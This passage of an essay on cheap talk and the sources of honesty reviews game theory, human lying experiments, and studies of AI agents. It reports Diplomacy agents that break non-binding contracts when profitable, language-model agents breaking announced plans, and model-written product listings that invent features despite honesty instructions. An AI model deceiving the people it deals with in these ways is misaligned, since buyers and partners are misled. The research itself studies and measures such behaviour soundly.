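The proof considers a designer who switches to the fully helpful rule. The result is the same whichever designer switches, because the user learns her best action. In equilibrium no designer gains by switching, so a switch can't raise the weighted average of their payoffs. That average is almost the same as the user's payoff, so she must already be doing nearly as well as she could.

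Two senders with biases of +0.3 and −0.3 satisfy the condition exactly. Their average loss is the receiver's loss plus 0.09. Two senders with biases of +0.3 don't satisfy it, because no weighting of their losses removes the bias they share. A single sender in this game would commit to full disclosure anyway, so competition matters more for senders like Sally, who would commit to hiding something.

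The result depends on commitment as well as competition, so it isn't a result about cheap talk. Collina and colleagues describe fixing a model's weights and releasing it as a form of commitment. They also tested their assumption on opinion-poll questions. Across a wide range of these, a weighted average of several language models' answers matched a person's opinions better than any single model's did. This supports the idea that different models' biases can partly cancel out, but it doesn't show that the models' designers compete in the way the theorem assumes.

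### Agreements and sanctions in Diplomacy

Repetition, sanctions and temptation all appear in experiments with Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate, then move at the same time, and may break any agreement. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) started with agents trained to play without talking and added algorithms for proposing and accepting contracts about the next move. Some contracts were promises not to attack, and others specified every move.

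When contracts were binding, agents that could negotiate won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that couldn't. Without binding contracts, agents called "deviators" accepted contracts and broke them whenever that looked profitable. The more sophisticated deviators won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their word.

Kramár and colleagues tried two defences. One type of agent stopped negotiating with anyone who had broken a contract with it. The other, a sanctioning agent, kept all its own contracts but chose its moves to maximise

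its own chance of winning − the deviator's chance of winning

for the rest of the game. Refusing to negotiate reduced the deviators' advantage, and sanctions reduced it further. When most of the players were sanctioning agents, deviators won less often than they did.

The researchers then optimised a deviator to play against six sanctioning agents. The deviator broke its first contract only when the immediate gain was above one threshold and the other players' ability to retaliate was below another.

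| | Promises not to attack | Contracts specifying every move |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts the optimised deviator kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Its advantage in wins over a sanctioning agent | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Average turn of its first breach | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a breach | 101 turns | 110 turns |

This resembles a sender using its good reputation to deceive when one round matters unusually much. Late in the game, a breach can be decisive and the victims have little time to respond. The optimised deviator won just over half of the games in which it broke a contract.

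The contracts in these later experiments were free to make and not binding, but each player could see afterwards whether its partner had kept the agreement. As in the repeated game, the sanctions depended on this check.

Kramár and colleagues built the willingness to punish into their agents rather than having them learn it. Punishing a deviator takes moves that an agent could have used to win, so an agent would sometimes do better by letting others punish. The researchers found that a population of sanctioning agents was only close to equilibrium and might become less cooperative if its members kept learning. The optimised deviator also learned very little, because the researchers adjusted its two thresholds but left the underlying neural networks unchanged.

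### Language-model agents in longer relationships

More recent experiments use language models, which don't need a special protocol to make promises. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play six games for ten rounds. In each round, each agent made a private plan, announced what it would do and then acted. Afterwards, the agents saw what everyone had done and rated how much they trusted each of the others.

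Repeating a game and making lies visible did not reliably produce honesty. In the Diner's Dilemma, a group splits the bill equally, so each person is tempted to order the expensive meal. When all five agents were copies of Claude Opus 4.6, they all broke their announcements in the first round, but only 6% did so in the second and 12–28% in later rounds. Copies of GPT-5.2 broke 90–100% of their announcements in every round. In a game where one player has to sacrifice something for the good of the group, the rate at which GPT-5.2 broke its announcements rose from 10% to more than 30%.

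Breaking an announcement didn't always hurt the other agents. Copies of Llama 4 Maverick broke 98.4% of their announcements, usually by announcing the expensive meal and then ordering the cheap one. They each earned 2.99 on average, compared with 2.00 for the GPT-5.2 agents, who ordered the expensive meal.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, tested a sanction in a simulated online market. Language models wrote product listings and often invented features to attract buyers, even when their instructions told them to be honest. The platform couldn't check the listings and saw only complaints, some of them from satisfied customers who complained by mistake. It lowered a seller's reputation, and so its sales, by

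penalty = c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

where D is the complaint rate, r is the seller's current reputation, and c and λ set the severity. The allowance τ means that a seller pays nothing for the few complaints an honest seller would get anyway. The penalty increases with reputation because the researchers assume that buyers check trusted sellers less carefully, so each lie produces fewer complaints.

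The platform thus used an unreliable check to make lying costly. The allowance addresses the problem that false alarms cause in the repeated game. With it, honest sellers kept all their sales, compared with 91% under a strong penalty without one. But the allowance also lets sellers lie a little, since a perfectly calculating seller could invent just enough to keep its complaint rate at τ.

The penalty alone barely changed how many claims the models invented. It worked only when the researchers also sent a seller a short note after its reputation fell, asking it to reconsider what might have reduced its reputation and sales. When later prompts kept a reminder of this lesson, the share of invented claims fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two models that had invented the most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. A general note sent at the same times had almost no effect.

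Yang and colleagues interpret this as self-interested honesty, because the models made things up freely when lying carried no penalty. But they also report that when the note appeared in every round, the models became more honest even without a penalty. The note's wording may therefore have caused some of the honesty that they attribute to the lost sales. They could separate the two effects by showing the same note at the same times to sellers whose reputation hadn't fallen.

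## People and language models as senders

The sellers in Yang and colleagues' market already had a language and whatever habits of using it they had picked up in training, so they didn't have to invent a code. People also start with a language and habits of using it. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the sender doesn't mind lying and can follow any chain of reasoning about what the receiver will conclude. Experiments with people cast doubt on both assumptions, and researchers have recently tested language models in the same game.

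### Lying for a dollar

In *Deception* (2005), Gneezy showed senders two ways of dividing some money and had them tell a receiver which one would earn the receiver more. The receiver chose an option without knowing any of the amounts. Option A always paid the receiver more and option B always paid the sender more, so a selfish sender who expected to be believed would recommend B. Another group chose between the same options with no message involved.

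| Option A (sender, receiver) | Option B (sender, receiver) | Senders who lied | People who chose B directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5, $6 | $6, $5 | 36% | 66% |
| $5, $15 | $6, $5 | 17% | 42% |
| $5, $15 | $15, $5 | 52% | 90% |

In the first two rows, a successful lie earned the sender one dollar, but senders lied half as often when the lie cost the receiver ten dollars instead of one. They lied most when they stood to gain ten dollars. Generosity can't fully explain why senders held back from lying, because in every row far more people were willing to take the money than to lie to get it.

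Most receivers (78%) followed the message. They didn't know the sender was biased, so they couldn't allow for it, which makes lying easier in this game than in Crawford and Sobel's. The count of lies may also miss some deception, because a sender who expects the receiver to do the opposite of what the message recommends can mislead by telling the truth.

### Reports that nobody can check

Researchers often use a die to study the reluctance to lie when people don't have to guess how a receiver will react. Each person rolls the die in private, reports the number and gets paid according to the report. Nobody can tell whether a particular person lied, but the average report shows how much the group exaggerated.

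Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2016) combined the results of such experiments in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, and the 2019 version covers 90 studies with 44,390 people in 47 countries. They put all reports on a scale where 0 is the average payoff from honest reporting and 1 is the highest possible payoff. The average was 0.234, so people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. If a die paid a dollar per spot, honest reports would average $3.50 and the highest possible claim would be $6, so a score of 0.234 would mean an average payoff of about $4.09.

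Raising the stakes hardly changed what people reported. The most that people could gain by misreporting ranged from a few cents to $50, and each extra dollar changed the average report by 0.005 or less. People who reported repeatedly exaggerated less than those who reported once.

In Kartik's model, a lie lowers the sender's payoff more the further it is from the truth. Abeler and colleagues tested whether such a penalty is enough to explain people's honesty. They had people draw from an urn with a low-paying and a high-paying result, and changed the chance of the high one from 10% to 60%. If the penalty depended only on the true result and the claim, people with a low draw would be equally willing to lie in both cases. Instead, the share of them who lied rose by almost 30 percentage points. A claim to have drawn the high result arouses less suspicion when that result is common.

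People also exaggerated less when the experimenters could see the true draw, even though a double-blind procedure protected participants from any consequences. Abeler and colleagues compared many explanations, and only two fitted all their evidence. In both, people want to be honest and also want to look honest.

These experiments have no receiver who acts on the report, and Abeler and colleagues deliberately left out sender–receiver games. *The truth about lies*, another 2019 meta-analysis, includes them among its 565 experiments. It describes earlier findings about when people behave dishonestly as partly unclear and even contradictory.

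### Senders who reveal too much

Cai and Wang (2006), in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, had people play Crawford and Sobel's game with five possible states. As the theory predicts, senders conveyed less information when their interests were further from the receiver's. But the messages revealed more about the state, and receivers relied on them more, than in the most informative equilibrium.

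Condorelli and Furlan cite this experiment, among others, for "slight under-communication relative to the most informative equilibrium", but Cai and Wang report the reverse. The mistake doesn't affect their simulations, but it affects their suggestion that simple reinforcement learners fit human behaviour better than equilibrium does. In their standard game, the learners communicated no more than the most informative equilibrium predicts, whereas Cai and Wang's players communicated more.

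Later results are consistent with Cai and Wang's. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, ran a similar five-state game with people in Taiwan and again found over-communication. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* reviews 25 years of evidence and finds little or no support for the prediction that senders divide the states into intervals. Senders instead seem to add something to the hidden number.

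Exaggerating is the first step in the argument against full honesty, where each time the receiver corrects for this, the sender exaggerates more. People seem to stop after a step or two. Economists call this level-k reasoning, where k is the number of steps, and it usually starts from a sender who tells the truth.

Suppose the bias is 0.12, a third of senders report the state, a third add 0.12 and a third add 0.24. Away from the ends of the range, a report of 0.60 then means that the state is 0.60, 0.48 or 0.36, all equally likely. A receiver who knows this chooses 0.48 and has an expected loss of

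(0.12² + 0² + 0.12²)/3 = 0.0096

which is less than a third of the 0.0352 in the two-interval equilibrium. Senders who disagree about how much to exaggerate can therefore reveal far more than senders in equilibrium.

The receiver gets the full benefit of the reports only by interpreting them correctly. A receiver who takes every report at face value has an expected loss of (0² + 0.12² + 0.24²)/3 = 0.024. Misreadings like this may help explain why senders and receivers in Cai and Wang's study earned about as much as in the most informative equilibrium, despite the extra information in the messages.

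Reluctance to lie would also lead to over-communication, so we can't tell from over-communication alone which explanation is right. Hsieh and Wang had the same people play a simpler version with three states, and their behaviour was closer to equilibrium. Having fewer states makes the game easier to think through but gives people no obvious reason to mind lying less, so the result suggests limited reasoning is at least part of the explanation. Cai and Wang also considered a model in which players make mistakes, but less often when they would lose more by it.

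### Giving a language model a bias

Hasani Balyani and colleagues used the uniform-quadratic game to test language models as advisers. In each prompt, they gave the model the true state to six decimal places, its bias and its payoff formula, and asked it for one short message to a receiver who would then choose a number between 0 and 1. The biases were 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12.

The researchers used three versions of the prompt. One described the game neutrally, one instructed the model to maximise its own payoff, and one cast it as an adviser for whom accurate and honest communication was important. They first tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B under a preregistered plan. They then added four models that reason at length before answering: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3. The researchers gave every model the same 200 states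 in each condition.

The receiver was a statistical procedure, not a person or model. It was fitted on most of a model's messages to estimate what state each message tended to indicate, then used those estimates to choose actions for the remaining messages. It therefore served as a receiver with long experience of that particular sender.

The researchers divide the state and the receiver's action into 20 equal bins each. Their main score is the mutual information between the two, divided by the total uncertainty about the state's bin, so 0 means babbling and 1 means full revelation. The benchmark for the two-interval equilibrium is 0.183. This is slightly lower than 0.83 bits divided by log₂ 20 (4.32 bits), which is 0.19, because the boundary at 0.26 falls inside a bin.

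The next table leaves out Llama, which broke the required format in 16.4% of its messages.

| Bias | Score in the most informative equilibrium | Average score of the models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| 0.01 | 0.529 | 0.960 |
| 0.04 | 0.327 | 0.907 |
| 0.08 | 0.221 | 0.852 |
| 0.12 | 0.183 | 0.815 |

Like people, the models revealed less as the bias grew, but they always revealed far more than the equilibrium allows. At a bias of 0.12, their score was about four and a half times the benchmark.

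### The state plus the bias

The messages were mostly bare numbers, typically the state plus the bias. With a bias of 0.01, a model that saw 0.40 would send 0.41, and 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of that sum.

This was true with the three prompts pooled, so at that bias the models must have added 0.01 even when asked to be honest. They also revealed almost the same amount of information whether the prompt asked them to be honest or to maximise their payoff.

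The addition gained the models nothing. If a model with a bias of 0.12 sends 0.52 whenever it sees 0.40, the procedure learns to choose 0.40 in response to 0.52. The model's loss is then 0.0144, the same as if it had told the truth. The models' median loss at this bias was 0.0163, much closer to 0.0144 than to the 0.0496 they would have had in the two-interval equilibrium. Adding 0.05 or 0.30 every time would have had the same result, so a constant exaggeration neither raises nor lowers a model's loss on this benchmark.

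The choice of receiver also affects which strategy is best. A biased sender does best by fully revealing the state to a receiver that has already learned its code, because the sender's average loss is always the receiver's plus b². Hasani Balyani and colleagues point out that the models would have had larger losses if they had played the equilibrium. The models' failure to divide the states into intervals therefore isn't a strategic mistake, and it doesn't show that they would give up an advantage to be honest.

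It isn't clear that the models were lying. Whether a message is a lie depends on its accepted meaning, and a bare "0.52" could mean "the state is 0.52" or "please choose 0.52". If the state is 0.40, the first is false, but the second accurately conveys what the sender wants. The benchmark measures how much a message reveals, not whether it is true. A test of honesty could require the model to complete a sentence such as "The state is…".

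### Telling the models how many intervals there are

As a hint, the researchers also told the models how many intervals the equilibrium divided the range into, but not where the boundaries were. They then checked whether each message named a correct interval, to within 0.005, that contained the true state.

| Messages that named a correct interval | b = 0.01 | b = 0.04 | b = 0.08 | b = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
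| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 98% | 99% | 96% | 84% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 80% | 65% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27% | 28% | 41% | 64% |
| Kimi-K3 | 41% | 45% | 20% | 21% |
| Each of the other four models | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |

All four reasoning models produced the correct boundaries at least some of the time, and the others almost never did. This doesn't prove that the reasoning models worked out the equilibrium, because the formula for the boundaries is standard and was probably in their training data.

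A second test used a hint with a false number of intervals, two more than any equilibrium can have. Checking the arithmetic would show that the first interval had a negative length. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored the false number and named an interval from the true equilibrium in 9% to 35% of its messages. The other models did so in at most 2% of theirs. GPT-5.5 often sent labels such as "Interval 9", so its good results with the correct hint could have come from applying a formula to whatever number it was given.

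The correct hint raised the models' loss as senders in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and bias, as we would expect with a receiver that had learned to interpret their messages.

The researchers nearly missed the models' success with the hint. Their original procedure took the first number in each message and treated all these numbers alike, so "Interval 7" became 7 and "between 0.51 and 0.74" became 0.51. At a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 named the seven correct intervals in 80% of its messages, but the procedure classed it as a sender with only two intervals. The researchers found the error by checking the messages' text directly. Another version of the receiver, which used a general-purpose numerical summary of each message, classified nearly full revelation as babbling. As with Lowe and colleagues' agents, the measure can go wrong even when the communication is simple.

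### Messages before a repeated game

Other experiments let language models announce plans. Lore and Heydari had pairs of small models, with seven to nine billion parameters each, play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In one condition, each agent sent a one-sentence message before every round. The instructions said that messages weren't binding and that agents should interpret them cautiously.

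The researchers drew a smooth curve through the average rate of cooperation in each round and measured how far the averages differed from it. When the prompt described the game as a business interaction, the typical gap for Qwen 2.5 7B fell from 0.41 without messages to less than 0.01 with them. The gap for Falcon 3 7B was already small without messages, and messages changed it much less.

An average can hide what individual agents do. If half the agents alternate between cooperating and defecting, and the other half alternate in the opposite order, the average cooperation rate stays at 50% even though every agent switches every round. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, therefore counted how often each agent changed its action from one round to the next. They tested four small models in four games, with six descriptions of the situation,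 and ran 100 pairs of agents for each combination, with and without messages.

Agents changed their action 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. Messages significantly reduced switching in 71 of the 96 combinations and significantly increased it in five. In all five, the game was described as a social or team interaction. Much of the average reduction came from two models, Qwen and Granite, whose switching fell by 83 and 74 percentage points. Switching fell by only 15 points for Gemma and 8 for Falcon.

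Cheap-talk theory explains how a message could help when agents need to know each other's plans. In Harmony, one of the four games, they don't need to, because A is always the better choice. It earns an agent 5 or 3, depending on what the other agent does, while B earns 1 or 0. Yet without messages, both Qwen agents switched between A and B in every round in 591 of 600 pairs. Messages reduced switching in this game by 43.5 points on average across the models, so they must have helped in some way other than by revealing plans. They may have interrupted a habit of alternating that the list of past moves had set off.

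Both agents also earned more on average when they could send messages, by 0.4 to 1.0 points per round depending on the game, because they both chose A more often. This measure of stability does not assess honesty, since an agent that promised to cooperate in every round and always defected would count as perfectly stable.

In one follow-up test, Lorè and colleagues replayed earlier games and changed only the latest message, to stress either mutual benefit or the sender's own interests. How much each wording steadied an agent's choices depended on its partner's last move. The agents therefore combined the message with the history of play in some way, though not necessarily by reasoning.

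### When talk makes models less cooperative

Larger models don't always benefit from talk. In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick in English, Arabic and Vietnamese. The prompt gave each agent a cooperative or selfish personality, and the agents played either one round or ten.

In the prisoner's dilemma, messages made Llama more cooperative in Arabic and in most of the English games, but less cooperative in Vietnamese. Messages made GPT-4o slightly less cooperative in all three languages. The rules and payoffs were the same in each language, so a theory based only on incentives can't explain why the effect on Llama changed direction.

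Talk usually helps people coordinate in the Battle of the Sexes, but GPT-4o agents coordinated better without messages over ten rounds. Llama agents tended to do better with messages in Vietnamese and slightly worse in English and Arabic, especially in single rounds. These results varied a lot, and each set-up had only ten runs.

Buscemi and colleagues also measured the length of the messages, in characters.

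| Average message length in the prisoner's dilemma | Two cooperative agents | Two selfish agents |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick, one round | 361 | 278 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, ten rounds | 670 | 627 |
| GPT-4o, one round | 296 | 203 |
| GPT-4o, ten rounds | 454 | 503 |

Buscemi and colleagues suggest that cooperative pairs write more to build trust, and they say GPT-4o follows the same pattern less strongly. Their figures support this for single rounds, but over ten rounds the selfish GPT-4o agents wrote more than the cooperative ones. When told the number of rounds in advance, Llama wrote longer messages in English and Arabic, while GPT-4o tended to write shorter ones. Length is a poor guide to how much a message reveals, since "0.52" was enough to reveal the state in the uniform-quadratic game.

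### Why the models reveal so much

Developers commonly train language models to be honest, and Hasani Balyani and colleagues expected this to make them reveal more than the equilibrium allows. The models did reveal more, but a sender trained to report the truth should have sent the state itself. They did that only when the bias was 0, where they had no reason to do anything else. Training may still make models informative without making them literally truthful. All eight models had been through instruction tuning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to follow requests, so the experiment had no untuned model to compare them with. In Yang and colleagues' market, models invented product features even when instructed to be honest, which is also evidence against a general habit of honesty.

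The models may instead be imitating people, since they learned from human writing and human senders also add something to the hidden number. But people differ in how much they add, whereas the models usually added exactly the bias, at least when it was small. They didn't need human examples to find that figure, because the payoff formula contains it and one version of the prompt states that the sender wants an action close to ω + b, where ω is the hidden number and b is the bias.

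The four models without extended reasoning may have been unable to work out a better lie, since they answered only 65% of simple questions about what each player wanted. The reasoning models answered 91% of them correctly and could often produce the equilibrium intervals when given the hint, but without it they still sent the state plus the bias. The prompt didn't specify what kind of receiver they faced. If a model assumed the receiver would believe every number, it had no reason to look for a better lie, because the state plus the bias is the best one possible against such a receiver.

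The models' behaviour also depends on some parts of the prompt. Asking for honesty or for the highest payoff changed little in the uniform-quadratic game, but naming the number of intervals completely changed the reasoning models' messages. In the other games, translating the prompt or describing the same payoffs differently could reverse the effect of talking. It is therefore risky to treat a result from one set of prompts as a fixed trait of the model.

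The simplest explanation for the messages in the uniform-quadratic game is that the models calculated the action their prompt set as the goal and then sent that number. Honesty training and imitation may have contributed, but neither is needed to explain the number. An experiment in which vague messages serve the sender better than exact ones would be more informative. For example, if the receiver answered "low" with 0.13 and every other message with 0.63, a sender with a bias of 0.12 would do best to follow the two-interval equilibrium, and a model that kept naming exact states would do worse. Hasani Balyani and colleagues plan to study a setting of this kind next.

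### A payoff in a prompt is not a reward

A language model given a bias in its prompt acts on a description of someone with that bias, not on a reward it was trained on. When Condorelli and Furlan gave their sender a bias, each round's result changed the estimates that determined its later messages. Hasani Balyani and colleagues tell a model that its payoff is −(a − ω − b)², where a is the receiver's action, but the model receives no payoff and its weights don't change. An agent whose prompt describes it as selfish is also acting on a description, so "selfish" there doesn't mean what "self-interested" means for a learning agent.

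People in the laboratory kept the money they earned by lying. Abeler and colleagues excluded studies with hypothetical payments for this reason, and the same rule would exclude every language-model experiment described here.

Prompted biases are still worth studying because a company can bias its sales assistant through a prompt. The experiments show how models with existing habits respond to such instructions, but not what a model would say after training that rewarded it for every sale.

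## Whether incentives rather than language explain honesty

An assistant rewarded for every sale can use the same English as one rewarded for satisfied customers. If only the first misleads people, it seems natural to blame the reward. Research on cheap talk invites a similar conclusion about honesty in general, and the argument has three premises:

1. Agents have the same symbols available under every reward scheme.
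2. How informative the symbols become depends on how far the agents' interests agree.
3. Nothing in a code obliges its user to speak truly.

So honesty comes from incentives and not from language.

The negotiation game seems to show that incentives, rather than language, explain honesty. Cao and colleagues gave the same meaningless symbols to prosocial and self-interested pairs of agents. The prosocial pairs developed a code, while the self-interested agents mostly sent a single symbol.

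In *Game theory, cheap talk and post‐truth politics*, Amadae (2018) traces the view that incentives explain honesty to Lewis and the game theorists who followed him. In their account, people signal truthfully when their interests align and deceive when they benefit from it. Amadae sides with the philosophers John Searle, Paul Grice and Jürgen Habermas, who hold that people couldn't communicate without some commitment to truth.

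### From informative messages to honest ones

The first two premises are about information, but the conclusion is about honesty. In Kartik's model, a sender who sees 0.20 and claims 0.71 is lying, even though the receiver can infer the exact state from the claim.

Honesty also requires something that can be true or false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives a common definition from Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, under which a speaker makes a statement by using an expression they believe has a standard use in some language, intending the listener to think they meant it in that use. Smoke signals and Morse code can be used to make statements in this sense. The symbols in the negotiation game have no standard use when training starts, so the agents can't yet make honest or dishonest statements. The self-interested agents' failure to develop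 a code is therefore a failure to communicate rather than dishonesty.

The comparison between the two kinds of pair also holds less constant than the first premise suggests, because both had the same symbols but neither had a language. Testing how incentives affect honesty would require changing the rewards of agents that already share a code. Blumenkamp and Prorok came close when they put a self-interested agent into a team with an established code, and its messages misled its teammates.

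We can also hold the rewards constant and change the channel. Cao and colleagues' self-interested pairs had a joint reward of 0.75 with symbols alone and 0.87 when they could also see each other's proposals. Unlike a symbol, a proposal has a meaning set by the rules of the game, and the rules also bind the sender to it. The higher reward could come from either difference, so it doesn't prove that the channel matters and rewards don't. Concluding from the first comparison that rewards matter and symbols don't relies on the same reasoning.

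### Meaning, belief and motive

When Sally tells Rayco "my ability is high", we can ask why the words mean what they do, why Rayco believes them and why Sally says them. "The source of honesty" could refer to the answer to any of these questions.

Sally's words mean the same thing whether she wants the job that suits her or always wants the demanding one, because other English speakers settle what they mean. But whether Rayco believes her depends on her payoffs. Sally may tell the truth to get the job she wants, or she may do so out of habit or conscience. Suppose she always wants the demanding job, and so has no incentive to be honest, but tells the truth out of conscience. If Rayco knows only her payoffs, it will still ignore what she says.

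Incentives explain why listeners believe a message better than they explain how messages get their meaning or why speakers tell the truth. A listener who knows that a speaker would say the same thing whatever the facts were has no reason to believe it, however clear the words are. Incentives may also help explain how meaning begins. Cao and colleagues connect their results to a hypothesis from research on language evolution that language can't emerge without cooperation. But that hypothesis is about how a language starts, and someone who learns an existing language may tell the truth for other reasons.

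It is easy to confuse meaning with belief. Amadae retells the philosopher Joseph Heath's example of a builder who calls out "block" or "slab" to an assistant, who fetches whatever the builder names. The builder then discovers he is paid by the hour, while the assistant is still paid by the job, so the builder sometimes gains by asking for the wrong thing. Heath says that "simply by acquiring this new incentive, all his speech suddenly becomes meaningless".

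The builder's calls can carry information even if he sometimes wants to mislead the assistant. Calling "slab" when the job needs a block wastes time only because the assistant understands the word and brings a slab. Suppose the job needs blocks and slabs equally often, and the builder wants a delay on one call in five, without the assistant knowing which. He names the wrong item on those calls and the right one on the rest. "Slab" is then correct four times in five, so the assistant does best by fetching a slab. The builder gets the result he wants every time, so neither has a reason to change. This code can last as long as the builder wants a delay less than half the time. Above that, his calls carry no information in equilibrium.

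### Shared interests aren't enough

According to the second premise, how informative messages are depends on how closely the players' interests agree. But two players with identical interests can still babble, meaning that their messages carry no information.

| | Sally and Rayco use an established code | They have no code |
|---|---|---|
| Sally wants the job that suits her | 2 | 1.5 |
| Sally always wants the demanding job | 1.5 | 1.5 |

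Rayco earns the extra half point only when its interests agree with Sally's and the two share a code. If either condition is missing, the whole gain disappears, so we can't credit it to incentives rather than language.

Learning agents also show that interests alone don't determine how much information messages carry. In Calvano and colleagues' study, the sender conveyed different amounts of information at the same bias, depending on how gradually it stopped experimenting.

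Amadae, following Heath, objects that Lewis excluded babbling from his theory for convenience, by leaving out strategies in which players choose at random. But leaving out those strategies wouldn't have excluded all babbling, because a sender who gives signal 1 in every state is babbling without any randomness.

A game theorist can reply that shared interests determine which equilibria exist, not which one the players reach. A shared language helps players find the informative one. Language can't create an equilibrium that the payoffs rule out, so if Sally always wants the demanding job, nothing she says will make her believable.

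This reply is right about players who care only about outcomes and reason their way to equilibrium, though Cai and Wang's players revealed more than any equilibrium allowed. But it weakens the second premise to the claim that interests limit how informative the symbols can become. It doesn't follow that language contributes nothing within that limit.

### Lewis on truthfulness and trust

Lewis himself gives a reason to doubt the third premise. In his 1975 paper "Languages and Language", he treats a language as an abstract pairing of sentences with meanings. "High" means high in one pairing and low in another, and both pairings exist whether or not anyone uses them. His earlier book, *Convention*, had already tied language to truthful use. The problem, according to *Lewis on languages and language* (2009), is to say what about people's behaviour makes one interpretation of their language correct.

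David Lewis argued that a population uses a language when it has a convention of truthfulness and trust in it. Speakers are truthful in a language if they try never to utter sentences that aren't true in it. Listeners are trusting if they expect this of speakers, and so tend to believe what they hear.

If Lewis is right, truthfulness is part of what it means for a population to have a language. A town where nobody tried to speak truly in English would not be using English. Nor could the whole town lie by always saying the opposite of what was true. If every sexton in Boston hung two lanterns for land and one for sea, and everyone read them that way, the sextons would be truthful in the reversed code. Lewis says the alternative to a convention of truthfulness in one language is truthfulness in another, not general untruthfulness.

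By Lewis's test, the players who kept adjusting until "high" meant below 0.26 are speaking a different language truthfully once both sides rely on the new meanings. Their senders would be lying if we judged the messages by the old meanings.

An individual can still lie. Lewis's man who lies in Welsh is still using Welsh, because other people keep the convention going. So the third premise is true of each speaker but not of the population as a whole.

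A game theorist would reply that the convention of truthfulness itself rests on incentives. In Lewis's theory, people keep to a convention because they expect others to keep to it and prefer to conform if others do. English speakers' interest in communicating with one another sustains truthfulness in English. We could then explain honesty by language and language by incentives, and the original thesis that incentives explain honesty would need little revision.

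But someone may prefer everyone else to tell the truth and still prefer to lie. Amadae points out that Lewis acknowledges this in *Convention*. Suppose a town has 1,000 people, a fully truthful town is worth 100 to each of them, and each liar lowers that by 0.1 for everybody. Someone who can gain 5 by lying is 4.9 better off as a liar while the others are still listening. If everyone reasons this way, each of them ends up with at most 5.

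Lewis supposes that members of the community are "habitually truthful" and used to expecting the same of others. Amadae says this begs the question, since the habit is what we wanted to explain. I think that is a fair objection to using Lewis to show that incentives produce honesty, but a weaker one to his account of meaning, which requires only that people are usually truthful, for whatever reason. Repeated dealings can give senders an incentive to be honest in some settings, such as when the receiver can check old reports. Where nobody can check, a habit of telling the truth is neither a payoff nor a rule of grammar, and the original argument doesn't account for it.

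Amadae also doubts that ordinary life contains enough situations of common interest to keep such a convention alive. The example of the builder's assistant suggests that it doesn't need that many, since he did best by taking the calls literally even though one in five was false. Listeners can also tell some situations apart, so they keep trusting strangers for directions while discounting what a salesman says about his own cars.

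### Habermas on claims to truth

Habermas objects to the picture of speech that the argument starts from. His objection relies on a distinction between strategic and communicative action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* describes an early version, in which strategic action is choosing efficient means to an end, while communicative action belongs to a separate category of interaction between people. In communicative action, people coordinate their plans by reaching agreement.

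Suppose a manager tells her staff that the office will close at three. On Habermas's account, she claims that this is true, that she is entitled to announce it and that she means what she says. If her staff challenge any of these claims, she owes them reasons. By contrast, someone who hangs a lantern merely to make Revere ride north doesn't owe anyone reasons. Habermas thinks strategic uses of language are parasitic on the kind that aims at understanding.

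Simpson (1992) argues in *Lying, Liars and Language* that a liar is intentionally untruthful and also insincerely invokes the listener's trust. The liar needs listeners who assume that statements are offered as true. On this view, a theory that treats every statement as a move to get a result omits the assumption that makes the move work.

Game theorists can accept most of this. A lie persuades nobody once the words have stopped carrying information, as the builder would find if he wanted delays most of the time. Lying therefore can't be universal, but that doesn't give any particular speaker a reason to tell the truth.

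Claiming that a statement is true also doesn't make it believable. Sally makes the same claim in both versions of her game, and Rayco should believe it in only one. Charness's players announced their plans on the same form in the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma, but in the second they mostly broke their word. Habermas could answer that he is describing an obligation speakers take on when they say something, which they can still ignore. That is a reasonable defence, but it doesn't explain what motivates speakers to honour the obligation or ignore it.

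Some evidence suggests that making a statement changes what people are willing to do. Gneezy found that people were more willing to take extra money directly than to lie for it, a difference that an account based only on money does not explain. The comparison isn't exact, because a lie worked only if the receiver followed it, and about one in five receivers did not.

### Whether the thesis can fail

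Defenders of the incentive thesis will say that Gneezy's senders dislike lying, and that this dislike is an incentive like any other. Critics can call this argument circular, because if every motive counts as an incentive, any honest act proves that the person had one.

A low-ability Sally who always wants the demanding job gets 2 if Rayco believes a lie and 1 if it believes the truth. Let c be how much she dislikes lying. She is honest if

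2 − c < 1

or in other words if c is more than 1. If she tells the truth we can say that c was 1.5, and if she lies we can say it was 0.5. Until we have some other way of finding c, neither answer explains anything.

One way to make the thesis that incentives explain honesty falsifiable is to restrict what counts as an incentive. Amadae, again following Heath, says that orthodox game theory ranks only outcomes, not the ways people reach them. The payoffs therefore exclude a preference for keeping promises, although broader versions of decision theory allow it. On this narrow reading, the thesis fails as a complete account of human honesty.

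The mathematics doesn't require lying to be costless. Kartik adds a cost of lying to the sender's payoff and solves the resulting game. But that game is no longer cheap talk, so we can't use it to defend a thesis about cheap talk.

An explanation based on aversion to lying also relies on language. Kartik's penalty for lying depends on which state the sender claims, so it can't apply in a code whose symbols don't yet mean anything.

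Explaining honesty by an aversion to lying doesn't have to be circular. Researchers can specify the aversion beforehand, then change the situation and see whether their explanation fails. Abeler and colleagues' urn experiment ruled out a version in which the penalty for lying depends only on the true result and the claim.

### A version that can be tested

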